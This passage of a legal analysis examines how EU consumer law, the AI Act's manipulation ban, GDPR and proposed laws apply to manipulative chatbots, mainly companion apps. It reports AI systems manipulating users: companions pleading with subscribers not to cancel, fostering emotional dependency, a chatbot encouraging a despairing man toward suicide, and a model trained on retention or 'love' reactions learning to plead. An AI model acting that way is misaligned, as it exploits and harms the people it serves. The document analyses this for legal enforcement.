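In paragraphs 86 to 90 of the Guidelines, the European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Physical harm includes damage to property. Financial and economic harm covers lost money, exclusion and instability, and the Commission gives the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Psychological harm is the hardest to prove because it can build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure. Several kinds of harm often occur together. For example, an addictive design may make people anxious, and the anxiety may disrupt their sleep and eventually damage their health.

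The list of harms does not include being manipulated, although many people would say that a subscriber whose companion chatbot tricked her into staying was harmed simply by losing some of her autonomy. If manipulation itself counted as a harm, every distorted decision would be harmful and the harm condition would be redundant. An example in paragraph 134 confirms that manipulation alone is not enough. The Commission places a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make smokers quit outside the ban, because the benefits to their health outweigh some temporary discomfort.

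The main example of psychological harm, in paragraph 88, is an AI companion that imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence what its users feel and think. They become emotionally dependent on it and behave like addicts, which may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. Paragraph 134 describes another companion that seems human and responds to emotions, which makes its users more engaged. The Commission considers this second companion lawful under the AI Act as long as it does not manipulate people in a way likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

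An authority cannot tell these two companions apart by their features, so it has to find out how the users are doing, for instance whether they sleep, work and see friends as they did before. The examples also leave open whether dependence is itself a significant harm or only a cause of one. Paragraph 134 lists it alongside serious harms, while paragraph 88 treats it as the cause of something worse. A court will probably want to see consequences it can assess, such as months of lost sleep or a lost job. Missing the character during a holiday would not be enough.

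### When harm is significant

The AI Act does not define significant harm, so the European Commission derives five factors by analogy from other EU law (paragraph 92):

- *Severity* requires objective and observable effects, such as a hospital stay or an emptied savings account.
- *Context and cumulative effects* include the person's existing state. Losing €500 is worse for someone who is already behind on the rent.
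- *Scale and intensity* concern how many people the system harms and how badly.
- *Vulnerability* can make a harm significant for a child that would be tolerable for an adult.
- *Duration and reversibility* matter because lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold. Short-term effects may not, unless they occur frequently.

The Commission is drawing on environmental law here, not consumer law. The two judgments it cites concern nature conservation, one involving cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea and the other a road across protected limestone in Ireland. The treaty article it relies on in paragraph 93 is the one on environmental policy. The analogy is loose, because people usually recover from a bad purchase, whereas the loss of limestone is permanent. Still, in the Irish case the Court of Justice accepted that the permanent loss of part of a habitat could be enough to stop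 the road, which supports giving irreversibility a lot of weight.

Deaths, injuries, serious effects on health and the destruction of property count as significant harm under the AI Act. A system that incites people to self-harm or violent crime also reaches the threshold. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not, although the Commission wants authorities to check whether the victims are children and how many there are. The Italian authority fined TikTok €10 million under consumer law over videos of teenagers bruising their own cheeks, but it would have found it much harder to justify a fine under the AI Act.

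### Whether small losses add up

A single conversation with a chatbot rarely causes anyone severe harm. Whether many small losses can together amount to significant harm depends on whether the same person bears them all.

Small harms to one person can clearly add up to significant harm. Recital 29 of the AI Act mentions harms that accumulate over time. Suppose a companion app sells messages for credits, and its manipulative replies lead a man to spend an extra €8 a day. No single payment is significant, but after a year he has lost €2,920. If he takes home €1,100 a month, that is more than a fifth of his annual income. The same loss might not be significant for somebody who earns ten times as much.

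The harm from lost time is harder to add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and the ban, argues that missing the chance to do the laundry is a trivial harm, while losing years to mindless scrolling can be significant. But the Commission does not include lost time among its types of harm, so an authority would have to show how the lost hours harmed the person's health, education or income. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective farewell kept people about 82 seconds longer. Ten such farewells a day would take about 83 hours a year, which would be irritating but would hardly harm a healthy adult.

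The answer is different when many people each lose a little. Suppose a companion chatbot's plea persuades 600 subscribers to stay for one more month at €10. They lose €6,000 in total, but only €10 each. An authority could point out that Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons" and that scale is one of the factors. The provider could answer with paragraph 91, where the European Commission writes that individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". The provider has the better argument, because if the total were enough, the threshold would mostly measure how many customers a company has. Scale should count when each person suffers a real but moderate harm, such as a loss of €300.

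The UCPD suits the €10 case much better. UPC, the Hungarian cable company, faced a fine over a bill of 5,243 forints.

### Reasonable likelihood

An authority can act before anyone is harmed. According to paragraph 94, it should ask whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate measures against it. The test is objective and draws on technical and scientific knowledge.

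In paragraph 84, the European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water. Its provider only wants to promote a healthy lifestyle but should expect that some users will follow the advice and that one may have a heart attack.

For this example to work, "reasonably likely" has to describe the risk across all users. Suppose 500,000 people use the chatbot, and each has a one in 50,000 chance of a heart attack caused by its advice. Each user is almost certainly safe, yet the provider should expect about ten heart attacks. The probability that none occurs is about *e*⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. The Commission says that Article 5 follows the logic of product safety, which counts against a provider who objects that the article requires likely harm to the particular person whose behaviour the system distorted. Under that logic, a manufacturer could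 not defend a fire risk in its toasters by pointing out that most of them are fine.

This also makes causation easier to prove than it may seem after a tragedy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on an app made by Chai Research. The paper concludes that it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone, because he was already in despair. That is true, and it would matter a great deal in a claim for damages. But an authority applying the AI Act can ask more generally whether a chatbot that promises despairing users a life with it in heaven is reasonably likely to contribute to self-harm among them.

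*Manipulation and the AI Act* also relies on the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British fourteen-year-old. The coroner found that she was depressed and affected by harmful online material when she fatally injured herself. The inquest is a useful example of an official finding that content accumulated over time can contribute to a death alongside an illness. But the paper goes too far in treating it as a precedent, since a British coroner's findings do not bind anyone in the EU or decide who is liable.

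### How a provider can escape the ban

Lawful persuasion is the broadest exception. In paragraphs 127 to 133, the European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear, though it may appeal to emotion. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent.

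The Commission's description of persuasion would be too demanding as a definition. The Commission expects persuasion to explain the AI system's objectives and functioning and to benefit both sides, and few advertisements do either. A shopping assistant that praises a laptop without explaining how it chose that laptop does not meet this description, but that alone does not breach Article 5, because the authority must still prove each condition. The description works better as a list of facts that help a provider.

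Compliance with other laws is one of these facts (paragraph 131). The UCPD is therefore relevant even without shared definitions. A trader whose chatbot exerts undue influence cannot cite compliance with the UCPD as evidence, however "purposefully manipulative" is interpreted.

Providers of language models will probably rely most on the exception for *incidental* manipulation. The Commission does not define the word. A sensible test would be whether the manipulation helps the system achieve what the company trained or instructed it to do. If a companion chatbot is rewarded in training for keeping subscribers and learns to plead with them, the pleading serves that goal and is not incidental. If a recipe assistant tells one user in 100,000 that only a heartless mother would skip dessert, the manipulation is probably incidental. Even then, the provider must have taken appropriate measures if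 significant harm was reasonably likely.

The exception for hallucinations (unintended false statements) requires warnings and safeguards and does not extend to sensitive settings such as health and elections. Providers of general chatbots will struggle with that limit, because people ask chatbots about symptoms and candidates whatever the provider intended. Consumer law is much stricter about unintended false statements, and in *UPC Magyarorszag* an honest typing error was enough to count as a misleading practice.

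*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on hallucination and regulation, is more concerned with answers that are accurate but misleading, and predicts that they will escape the ban. It is right that the harm threshold will exclude most of them, but it wrongly describes the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the Commission does not require intent (paragraph 83). The Commission also cites the Court's case law to show that accurate information can mislead through its presentation (paragraph 80).

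Precautions matter to several of these exceptions. Paragraph 95 recommends transparency, user controls, and compliance with the law and industry standards, but an authority should check whether these measures work. After the Belgian man's death, Chai Research placed a notice about support services beneath unsafe content. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the chatbot still recommended self-harm before the notice appeared. Labelling a companion as an AI may also achieve little, because users can become attached to a character they know is software.

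It is less certain that precautions are a defence, since Article 5(1)(a) does not mention them. The new bans on AI-generated intimate material and child sexual abuse material do mention them. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider breaches these bans if such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Neither ban requires significant harm.

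An authority could therefore argue that the legislature writes a safeguards test into a ban when it wants one. The provider would reply that a system with good safeguards is not reasonably likely to cause harm, so the older ban leads to the same result without mentioning them. This reply is convincing when the safeguards reduce the risk. It does not help a provider that tried hard to reduce the risk and failed, and that provider risks breaching Article 5 as worded.

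Finally, the European Commission disregards harm from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee (paragraph 96). In recital 29, this idea limits when one may assume an *intention* to distort behaviour, but the Commission applies it to the causal link, which is more generous to providers. The exception should not cover a user's depression merely because it began before the first conversation. The provider of a companion chatbot can foresee that some users will be depressed, and a person's existing state is one of the factors that can make harm more severe.

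### Arguments for and against borrowing from consumer law

The UCPD has no equivalent of the harm condition, so it is unclear how far the rest of the comparison holds. The shared wording, recital 29 and the aim of applying the two laws consistently all support borrowing from consumer law. Consistency also matters in practice, because two authorities may examine the same message from a shopping assistant, and a company can hardly design it around two different meanings of an informed decision.

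The main argument against borrowing from consumer law is that the European Commission, in paragraph 57, calls for a narrow interpretation of all the bans in Article 5. Its first reason is that violations interfere most with the freedoms of others. This is odd, because such practices would seem to deserve a broad ban. Its second reason is the level of the fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This reason is better, because heavy penalties call for predictable rules. The UCPD, by contrast, aims at a high level of consumer protection, so the Court often interprets it broadly.

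The contrast is weaker than it looks because the AI Act also aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission relies on that aim in paragraph 93 to include indirect harm, and in paragraph 115 it recommends precaution where vulnerable groups are at risk. The ban's conditions also already make it narrow. A court could be strict about which techniques and harms qualify and still use consumer law to interpret what counts as an impaired decision.

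The narrow reading is a stronger objection to borrowing the UCPD's broader ideas about vulnerability. The Parliament's 2023 text, as Zhong and colleagues quote it, would have protected people from systems that exploit their "known or predicted personality traits". The legislature dropped those words, so a court is unlikely to bring them back through consumer law.

Another objection is that the AI Act covers decisions that involve no transaction. Consumer law is designed for people choosing between offers. Its average consumer reads labels and compares prices, and no judgment explains how that person would respond to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The average consumer would presumably refuse, so a strict test based on that standard would exclude some of the worst cases. The AI Act also covers harm to third parties. In 2023 an English court heard the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had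 set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow and had been told by a chatbot, when he asked, that he would succeed. Concepts developed for misleading prices are of little use in such a case.

Consumer law's test of an informed decision is also hard to apply to voting. An authority can check whether a customer had the relevant facts about a laptop, but people vote out of loyalty, anger or a liking for the candidate. An official would take a serious risk by ruling that some of them had not made an informed decision. Significant harm is also hard to establish. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could have a "significant effect" under EU data protection law without causing significant harm. A chatbot that manipulates voters is therefore more likely to infringe other rules, such as those on political advertising, unless it also incites violence or does comparable damage.

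The last objection is that the AI Act has its origin in product safety. The UCPD is about how a trader treats consumers, whereas the AI Act is also about whether a system is safe enough to be on the market. Its bans can therefore apply before anybody has used the system, and foreseeable misuse and precautions matter so much for the same reason. The focus on safety also makes a single conversation less decisive. One wrong answer was a complete infringement in *UPC Magyarorszag*, but under the AI Act one manipulative reply is mainly evidence about the system, and the authority would want to know how often it recurs.

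### Which concepts are likely to carry over

The product-safety objection is the strongest of the three, but it affects some concepts much more than others. The table below is a prediction, and the Court of Justice may well decide some points differently.

| Concept in consumer law | Likely to carry over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Whole | The legislature copied the phrase |
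| A likely effect on the decision is enough | Whole | The Commission adopts the rule, and preventing harm requires it |
| Accurate information and ordinary biases can distort a decision | Whole | This is true of decisions on any subject |
| Average consumer | In part | It suits standard messages, but the AI Act also protects "a person" |
| Undue influence | In part | It helps to identify pressure, but the AI Act requires no position of power |
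| Vulnerable consumer | In part | Both laws cover age and disability or infirmity, but the AI Act omits credulity |
| Professional diligence | In part | It becomes evidence that the provider took precautions |
| A practice towards one consumer is enough | In part | Harm to one person can suffice, but a freak reply may be incidental |
| Transactional decision | Not at all | The AI Act covers any decision |
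| Blacklist of practices that are always unfair | Not at all | Every condition of the ban needs proof in each case |
| Infringement without harm | Not at all | The AI Act expressly requires significant harm |

The prediction about impaired decisions is the safest, but the threshold could still come to differ between the two laws. The Commission explains "appreciable" impairment as a *substantially* reduced ability to decide, which sounds stricter than "appreciable" itself. A court that wanted a narrow ban could adopt that explanation for the AI Act but not for the UCPD, so that the same phrase would require slightly more impairment under the AI Act.

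The comparison is least certain for undue influence. If a companion chatbot makes a subscriber feel guilty about leaving, a court may find it helpful to consider the courier's remark about his performance assessment in *Orange Polska*. Or it may decide that "purposefully manipulative" describes something more calculated than that remark. Much will depend on the first case. If it involves a suicidal teenager, judges will have little reason to discuss *Orange Polska*, and may not use the case law on aggressive practices at all.

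The Guidelines could also help authorities apply the UCPD. Its standard of professional diligence depends on what one can reasonably expect of a trader, and the Guidelines describe in some detail what the Commission expects of a company that runs a chatbot. A consumer authority could cite the recommended user controls and testing as evidence of that standard, even where the harm falls well short of the significant harm that the AI Act's prohibition requires. The Guidelines are not binding, so the trader could show that it protected its customers equally well by other means.

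## Choosing the law and the authority to enforce it

A single message in which a companion chatbot pleads with a subscriber not to cancel may infringe several EU laws. The plea can be an aggressive practice under the UCPD and, if it causes significant harm, manipulation banned by the AI Act. If it draws on what the subscriber has revealed about her father's death, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also applies.

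### The same plea under three laws

| | UCPD | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The trader | The provider, the deployer or both | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data |
| Who acts | Consumer authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office | Data protection authorities |
| What they must prove | Undue influence and a likely effect on a transactional decision | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision, and significant harm or its reasonable likelihood | Unlawful use of personal data, for example without a legal basis |
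| Highest fine | National law sets it, but in coordinated cases it must be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What the subscriber can claim | Compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract | Nothing under the AI Act itself, though she can complain to the authority | Compensation, including for distress |

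If a retailer installs a shopping assistant built by a software company, a consumer authority can hold the retailer responsible for what the assistant tells customers without establishing which company caused it to say those things. Under the AI Act, an authority can act against either company, which matters if the builder trained the assistant to pressure customers and the retailer did not know. A start-up that sells a companion app running on another company's language model is normally both the trader under consumer law and the app's provider under the AI Act.

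Market surveillance authorities mostly check that products on sale are safe. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has the same powers as these authorities over a system whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, added two bans to Article 5 and left the bans on manipulation and exploitation in force. In its proposal for that regulation, the Commission sought to give the AI Office exclusive competence over systems built on their provider's own model. A national authority should therefore check the amended Article 75 before it investigates the provider of such a system.

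### How large a fine can be

Suppose a companion company has a worldwide turnover of €400 million, of which €60 million comes from the three member states where subscribers received the plea. The AI Act and the GDPR each cap the fine at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, the fixed amounts are higher: €35 million under the AI Act, where 7% of turnover is €28 million, and €20 million under the GDPR, where 4% is €16 million. In a coordinated consumer case, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the €60 million, which is €2.4 million.

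The 4% rule dates from a 2019 amendment to the UCPD and applies only when authorities act together through the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network. If they have no information on turnover, the maximum must be at least €2 million. In purely national cases, each member state sets its own limit. Italy's limit has been €10 million since 2023, so for a company of this size an Italian case could end in a larger fine than a coordinated one.

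The AI Act is more lenient with small and medium-sized companies, capping their fines at the lower of its two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million would risk a fine of at most €350,000.

### What consumers and their organisations can claim

Fines go to the state, but since May 2022 Article 11a of the UCPD has also required member states to give harmed consumers their own remedies. A subscriber who paid €10 a month for another year because of the chatbot's plea to stay could ask for her €120 back. National law sets the conditions, and her main difficulty would be proving that she stayed because of the plea and not because she changed her mind.

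The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. If the chatbot made the subscriber ill, she may have a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not the money she wasted on the subscription. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

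Hardly anyone will sue to recover €10, so the Representative Actions Directive (2020) lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers for infringements of the UCPD, the GDPR or the AI Act. The organisations can ask a court to stop a practice or to order redress such as refunds.

When the unlawful practice is a plea to stay, it is hard to work out who is owed a refund. In the earlier A/B test example, the plea kept 600 subscribers who would otherwise have left, but there was no way to tell which of the 2,100 who stayed they were. A court could refund everyone, which would overcompensate the 1,500 who would have stayed anyway, or, if national law allows such an estimate, give each of the 2,100 about 29% of a full refund. An order to stop the plea avoids this problem, so it will often be the more realistic goal.

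### Why an authority may prefer consumer law

The AI Act allows much higher fines than the UCPD, but its ban on manipulation has a condition of significant harm that the UCPD lacks, and most manipulative chatbot messages do too little damage to meet it. A market surveillance authority that brought the first case under the ban would also have to defend its reading of nearly every word in it.

The authority's experience also matters. Officials who have investigated subscription traps know what to ask a company about cancellations. Those who normally test toys or radio equipment may know less about sales pressure than about product safety, but they will be better at judging whether a company tested its system properly.

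Consumer law is the wrong choice for some chatbots. It does not apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm without any link to a product, and a modest fine for an unfair sales practice would be a poor response to one that endangers its users. Authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market under the AI Act, while a consumer authority usually prohibits a practice and leaves the product on sale. Prohibiting the practice is enough when a chatbot pleads with users not to cancel their subscriptions.

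### How the law limits double punishment

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice applied it to consumer law in *Volkswagen Group Italia* (C-27/22) in 2023. The AGCM had fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over diesel cars fitted with software to cheat emissions tests. In 2018 German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion. Volkswagen accepted the German fine, which became final while its appeal against the Italian fine was still pending.

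The Court held that a fine for unfair commercial practices counts as criminal for this purpose if it is meant to punish and is severe. If the facts were the same, Italy could not keep its fine, even though it had acted first. An exception applies only if clear rules make it foreseeable that both proceedings are possible, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties are proportionate to the seriousness of the offence. In the earlier *bpost* case (C-117/20), the Court also asked whether the two laws pursue different legitimate aims.

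The last point should be easy to satisfy for the UCPD and the AI Act, because recital 29 of the AI Act describes them as complementary. Coordination is harder because the two authorities may be in different ministries or countries. An authority setting a fine under Article 99(7) of the AI Act must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. Under the UCPD, authorities are to consider penalties for the same infringement in other member states.

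An operator facing a small consumer fine and a large one under the AI Act could accept the small one quickly and then argue that it blocks the other. Authorities can reduce this risk by agreeing early on who will punish what. The consumer authority might only order the operator to stop the plea, since such an order is not normally a punishment. The problem also does not arise when the penalties concern different facts, so a data protection fine for missing age checks does not prevent a consumer authority from punishing the plea.

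### Consumer cases about chatbots

The best-known consumer proceedings about chatbots concern false answers. In 2025 the AGCM opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the legal grounds as Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code. These cover professional diligence, misleading statements and misleading omissions, so the case did not concern undue influence.

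DeepSeek's only warning had been a general notice that replies were "for reference only", with no Italian translation. According to GALA, the AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 after accepting four sets of commitments:

- a permanent notice in Italian below the input box, and another on the registration page;
- an extra notice when users ask about sensitive matters such as law, medicine or money;
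- an Italian translation of the terms and conditions;
- work on reducing hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to reliable outside sources.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM, 2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that it had closed this case and two similar ones without finding an infringement. The other two cases involved Mistral, a French developer, and the Turkish firm behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. In its note *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the law firm BDK Advokati sees the investigations as evidence that authorities can use existing consumer law alongside the AI Act.

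The cases are weak precedents for manipulation because the companies' commitments left the legal questions open. Notices would not help a subscriber who already knows that her companion is software. The promise to change how the models work is more useful because it shows that an authority can obtain technical changes through consumer law. In a case about an AI companion, the equivalent would be retraining the model so that it no longer generates pleas.

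Two regulators also disagreed in the DeepSeek case. The AGCM asked AGCom, the Italian communications authority, for its opinion. AGCom declined to give one because it considered DeepSeek an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces, and it reserved the right to act. The AGCM replied that DeepSeek generates its own text, that its search function is optional, and that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact in any case.

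The reply about consumer law is the stronger one, and it has since become more important. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in September 2026, as Help Consumatori's *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox, Commissione europea* reports. That makes it harder to argue that chatbots fall outside the DSA altogether. But the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers, so a consumer authority would normally deal with sales pressure, even for ChatGPT.

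A newer Italian case comes closer to an aggressive practice. On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the AGCM had opened proceedings against Use AI, which sells access to several companies' models through one subscription. The authority suspects Use AI of two unfair practices. The first is informing consumers poorly about how a trial becomes a monthly subscription, how subscriptions renew, what limits apply, and the risk of hallucinations. The second is failing to tell consumers about their right to withdraw within fourteen days and obstructing their use of it.

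Obstacles to leaving are one of the factors in Article 9 of the UCPD, so the second practice could support a finding of aggression. But the alleged pressure does not come from anything a chatbot wrote. The AGCM has 270 days to finish the case.

### Data protection cases about companions

Most enforcement against companion chatbots has come from data protection authorities. In February 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, provisionally blocked Replika, an app whose users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the app, €5 million. The statement announcing the fine, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), gives three grounds. When the Garante blocked the app, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check users' ages, although it said it excluded minors.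 Luka appealed.

The Garante did not decide whether Replika manipulated anybody, although its 2023 order also objected to replies that were unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. The case is still useful to a consumer authority because the company, Luka, had to explain how it improved its model. According to the full decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka said it used users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "offensive", and their ratings of whether a conversation left them happy, neutral or sad, combined with short extracts from the conversations. An authority investigating a chatbot's plea would want this information, since a model rewarded for "love" reactions may learn to ask for them.

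In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) lists deficient privacy information and delays in assessing the risks to users' data and in appointing an EU representative. The authority also found weaknesses in age checks and in the protection of minors. The company must make its age checks work, stop blocked minors from registering again, and make minors' profiles private by default. It had 120 days to report back. The decision did not concern what the characters write when a user tries to leave.

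A third Italian case shows that a decision can be annulled if the wrong authority makes it. In 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of a data breach. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged infringements. Consumer authorities are less exposed to this problem, because the UCPD has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that often gives the lead to the authority where a company has its main EU establishment.

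None of these decisions settles whether the operator of an AI companion may have it plead with a customer. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws that would change this to different degrees.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The proposed DFA regulation, COM(2026) 1100, would keep the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices and add about twenty duties for digital commerce in a new Chapter III. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that any breach of Chapter III would be unfair in itself, so the authority would not have to prove power, pressure or a changed decision separately.

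Article 10, the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces, would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. Annex I would gain a list of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. If it became common for companion chatbots to send users pleas not to cancel, the Commission could use the list to ban that practice specifically.

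Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. This matters for chatbots that make ordinary telephone calls, because such calls may not count as online interfaces. By contrast, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the concern that extending a list of absolute bans may come close to deciding the essential elements of a law, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature.

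Some of the more specific rules would affect companion apps too. Under Article 14, an app that sells messages for gems would have to show what the gems are worth in real money. If minors use the app, the app would have to disable the currency for them unless a parent agrees. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health data. An app could not use a subscriber's depression to target advertisements, but her father's death is not in itself sensitive data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include one.

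Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough when AI agents buy for them. The confirmation that Article 26 would require may protect a consumer less than the duty to disclose payments does, because someone who has delegated her shopping to save time may confirm whatever the agent proposes.

### Addictive design and simulated relationships

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the DFA and the proposed EU KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the DFA would let users turn off addictive features. The Commission was already considering this option in early 2025, when the head of its consumer law unit mentioned it in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At that stage, the Commission was also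 considering turning these features off by default.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that "addictive design" is an invented category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television. The first two objections are irrelevant because consumer law has never required a practice to make anybody ill. The third is stronger because "excessive" implies a normal amount of use, and nobody has established what that is for companion chatbots.

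Digital rights groups think the proposal asks too little of companies. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, welcomes several of the new rules but argues that users are still left with too much responsibility for fighting manipulation. Before the proposal, EDRi had called for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026).

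This criticism is persuasive for companion chatbots, because the users most attached to a character are the least likely to switch off what makes them attached. Article 29 of the DFA, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with Chapter III, may partly address this problem. If a user tries to switch it off and the character begs him not to, the trader would probably breach that article.

It is less clear whether simulated affection itself counts as an addictive feature. Before the proposal, Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argued that existing EU rules were insufficient for AI companions and that the DFA should fill the gap. Under a definition based on compulsive or excessive use, a nightly notification that the character is waiting would be easy to classify as addictive. A character's warm personality would be harder to classify, because it is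 also what the customer pays for. In a case involving an adult user, an authority would be safer relying on Article 10 and the inherited rules on undue influence.

### Enforcement by the Commission

The change from a directive to a regulation is also meant to let the Commission enforce some consumer law itself, which it can only do if the rules apply directly. Article 30(4) would let it investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current rules on cooperation define these as infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, together representing at least two thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle a companion app with customers in three countries.

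The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If the company with a turnover of €400 million operates across the EU, that is up to €24 million, ten times the €2.4 million in the earlier example. The maximum national fine in coordinated cases would still have to be at least 4%. Penalties under consumer law would then be nearly as high as the AI Act's without requiring significant harm, so authorities would have even less reason to start with the AI Act when a chatbot is selling something.

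According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year. The figure includes the value of lost time, which the Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act leave out of their list of harms. The DFA would apply twelve months after it enters into force. That is a short time to redesign so many interfaces, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, but companies will have considerably longer in practice because Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

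### Emotional dependency in the EU KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, addresses AI companions more directly but would protect only minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch, and all but very small providers would have to continue monitoring those risks afterwards. Social networks and games could not activate such chatbots automatically or encourage minors to use them.

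Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement goes further than Article 14, which would still allow a friendly character if it is unlikely to make children dependent. Under that article, a homework assistant could lawfully congratulate a child on a good mark, but probably could not tell her it was lonely all day while she was at school.

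Article 14 would not require an authority to show a transactional decision, pressure or significant harm, which raise some of the hardest questions under the present laws. But the authority would need to predict dependency, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can say where attachment ends and dependency begins. A child may confide in a companion chatbot for months without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, although training can make a model agreeable and affectionate without anyone designing a "feature". This omission matters less because the article covers the system's behaviour, however it arose.

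The proposal would also normally bar a chatbot from using what a minor told it in earlier conversations, because stored confidences can reinforce harmful patterns. For minors, this would largely avoid the dispute over whether a trader is aware of a misfortune its system has saved, since the character could not mention a death the child disclosed months ago. Roeingh points out that forgetting can also be dangerous, for instance if a child spoke of suicide the night before. Article 14 allows for this with an exception for safety. The exception will need limits, because a provider could otherwise keep nearly everything a child says in case it proves relevant.

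Unlike social media, chatbots would not have a clear minimum age. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions whether this fits how children use them. In a survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. These figures show that dependency is a realistic concern for general chatbots as well as companion chatbots, which supports the Commission's decision to cover both. It is still unclear whether a minimum age would work better, since many of these children also use AI for schoolwork and a ban would prevent that too.

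## Three chatbots taken through the test

The three chatbots below, their users and all the figures about them are invented. No authority or court is known to have decided a case quite like any of them, so the results are predictions under the law in force in December 2026. Each case assumes that the authority can prove the facts, which in practice would be much of its work. The confidence percentages are rough judgements.

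### The companion that resented every goodbye

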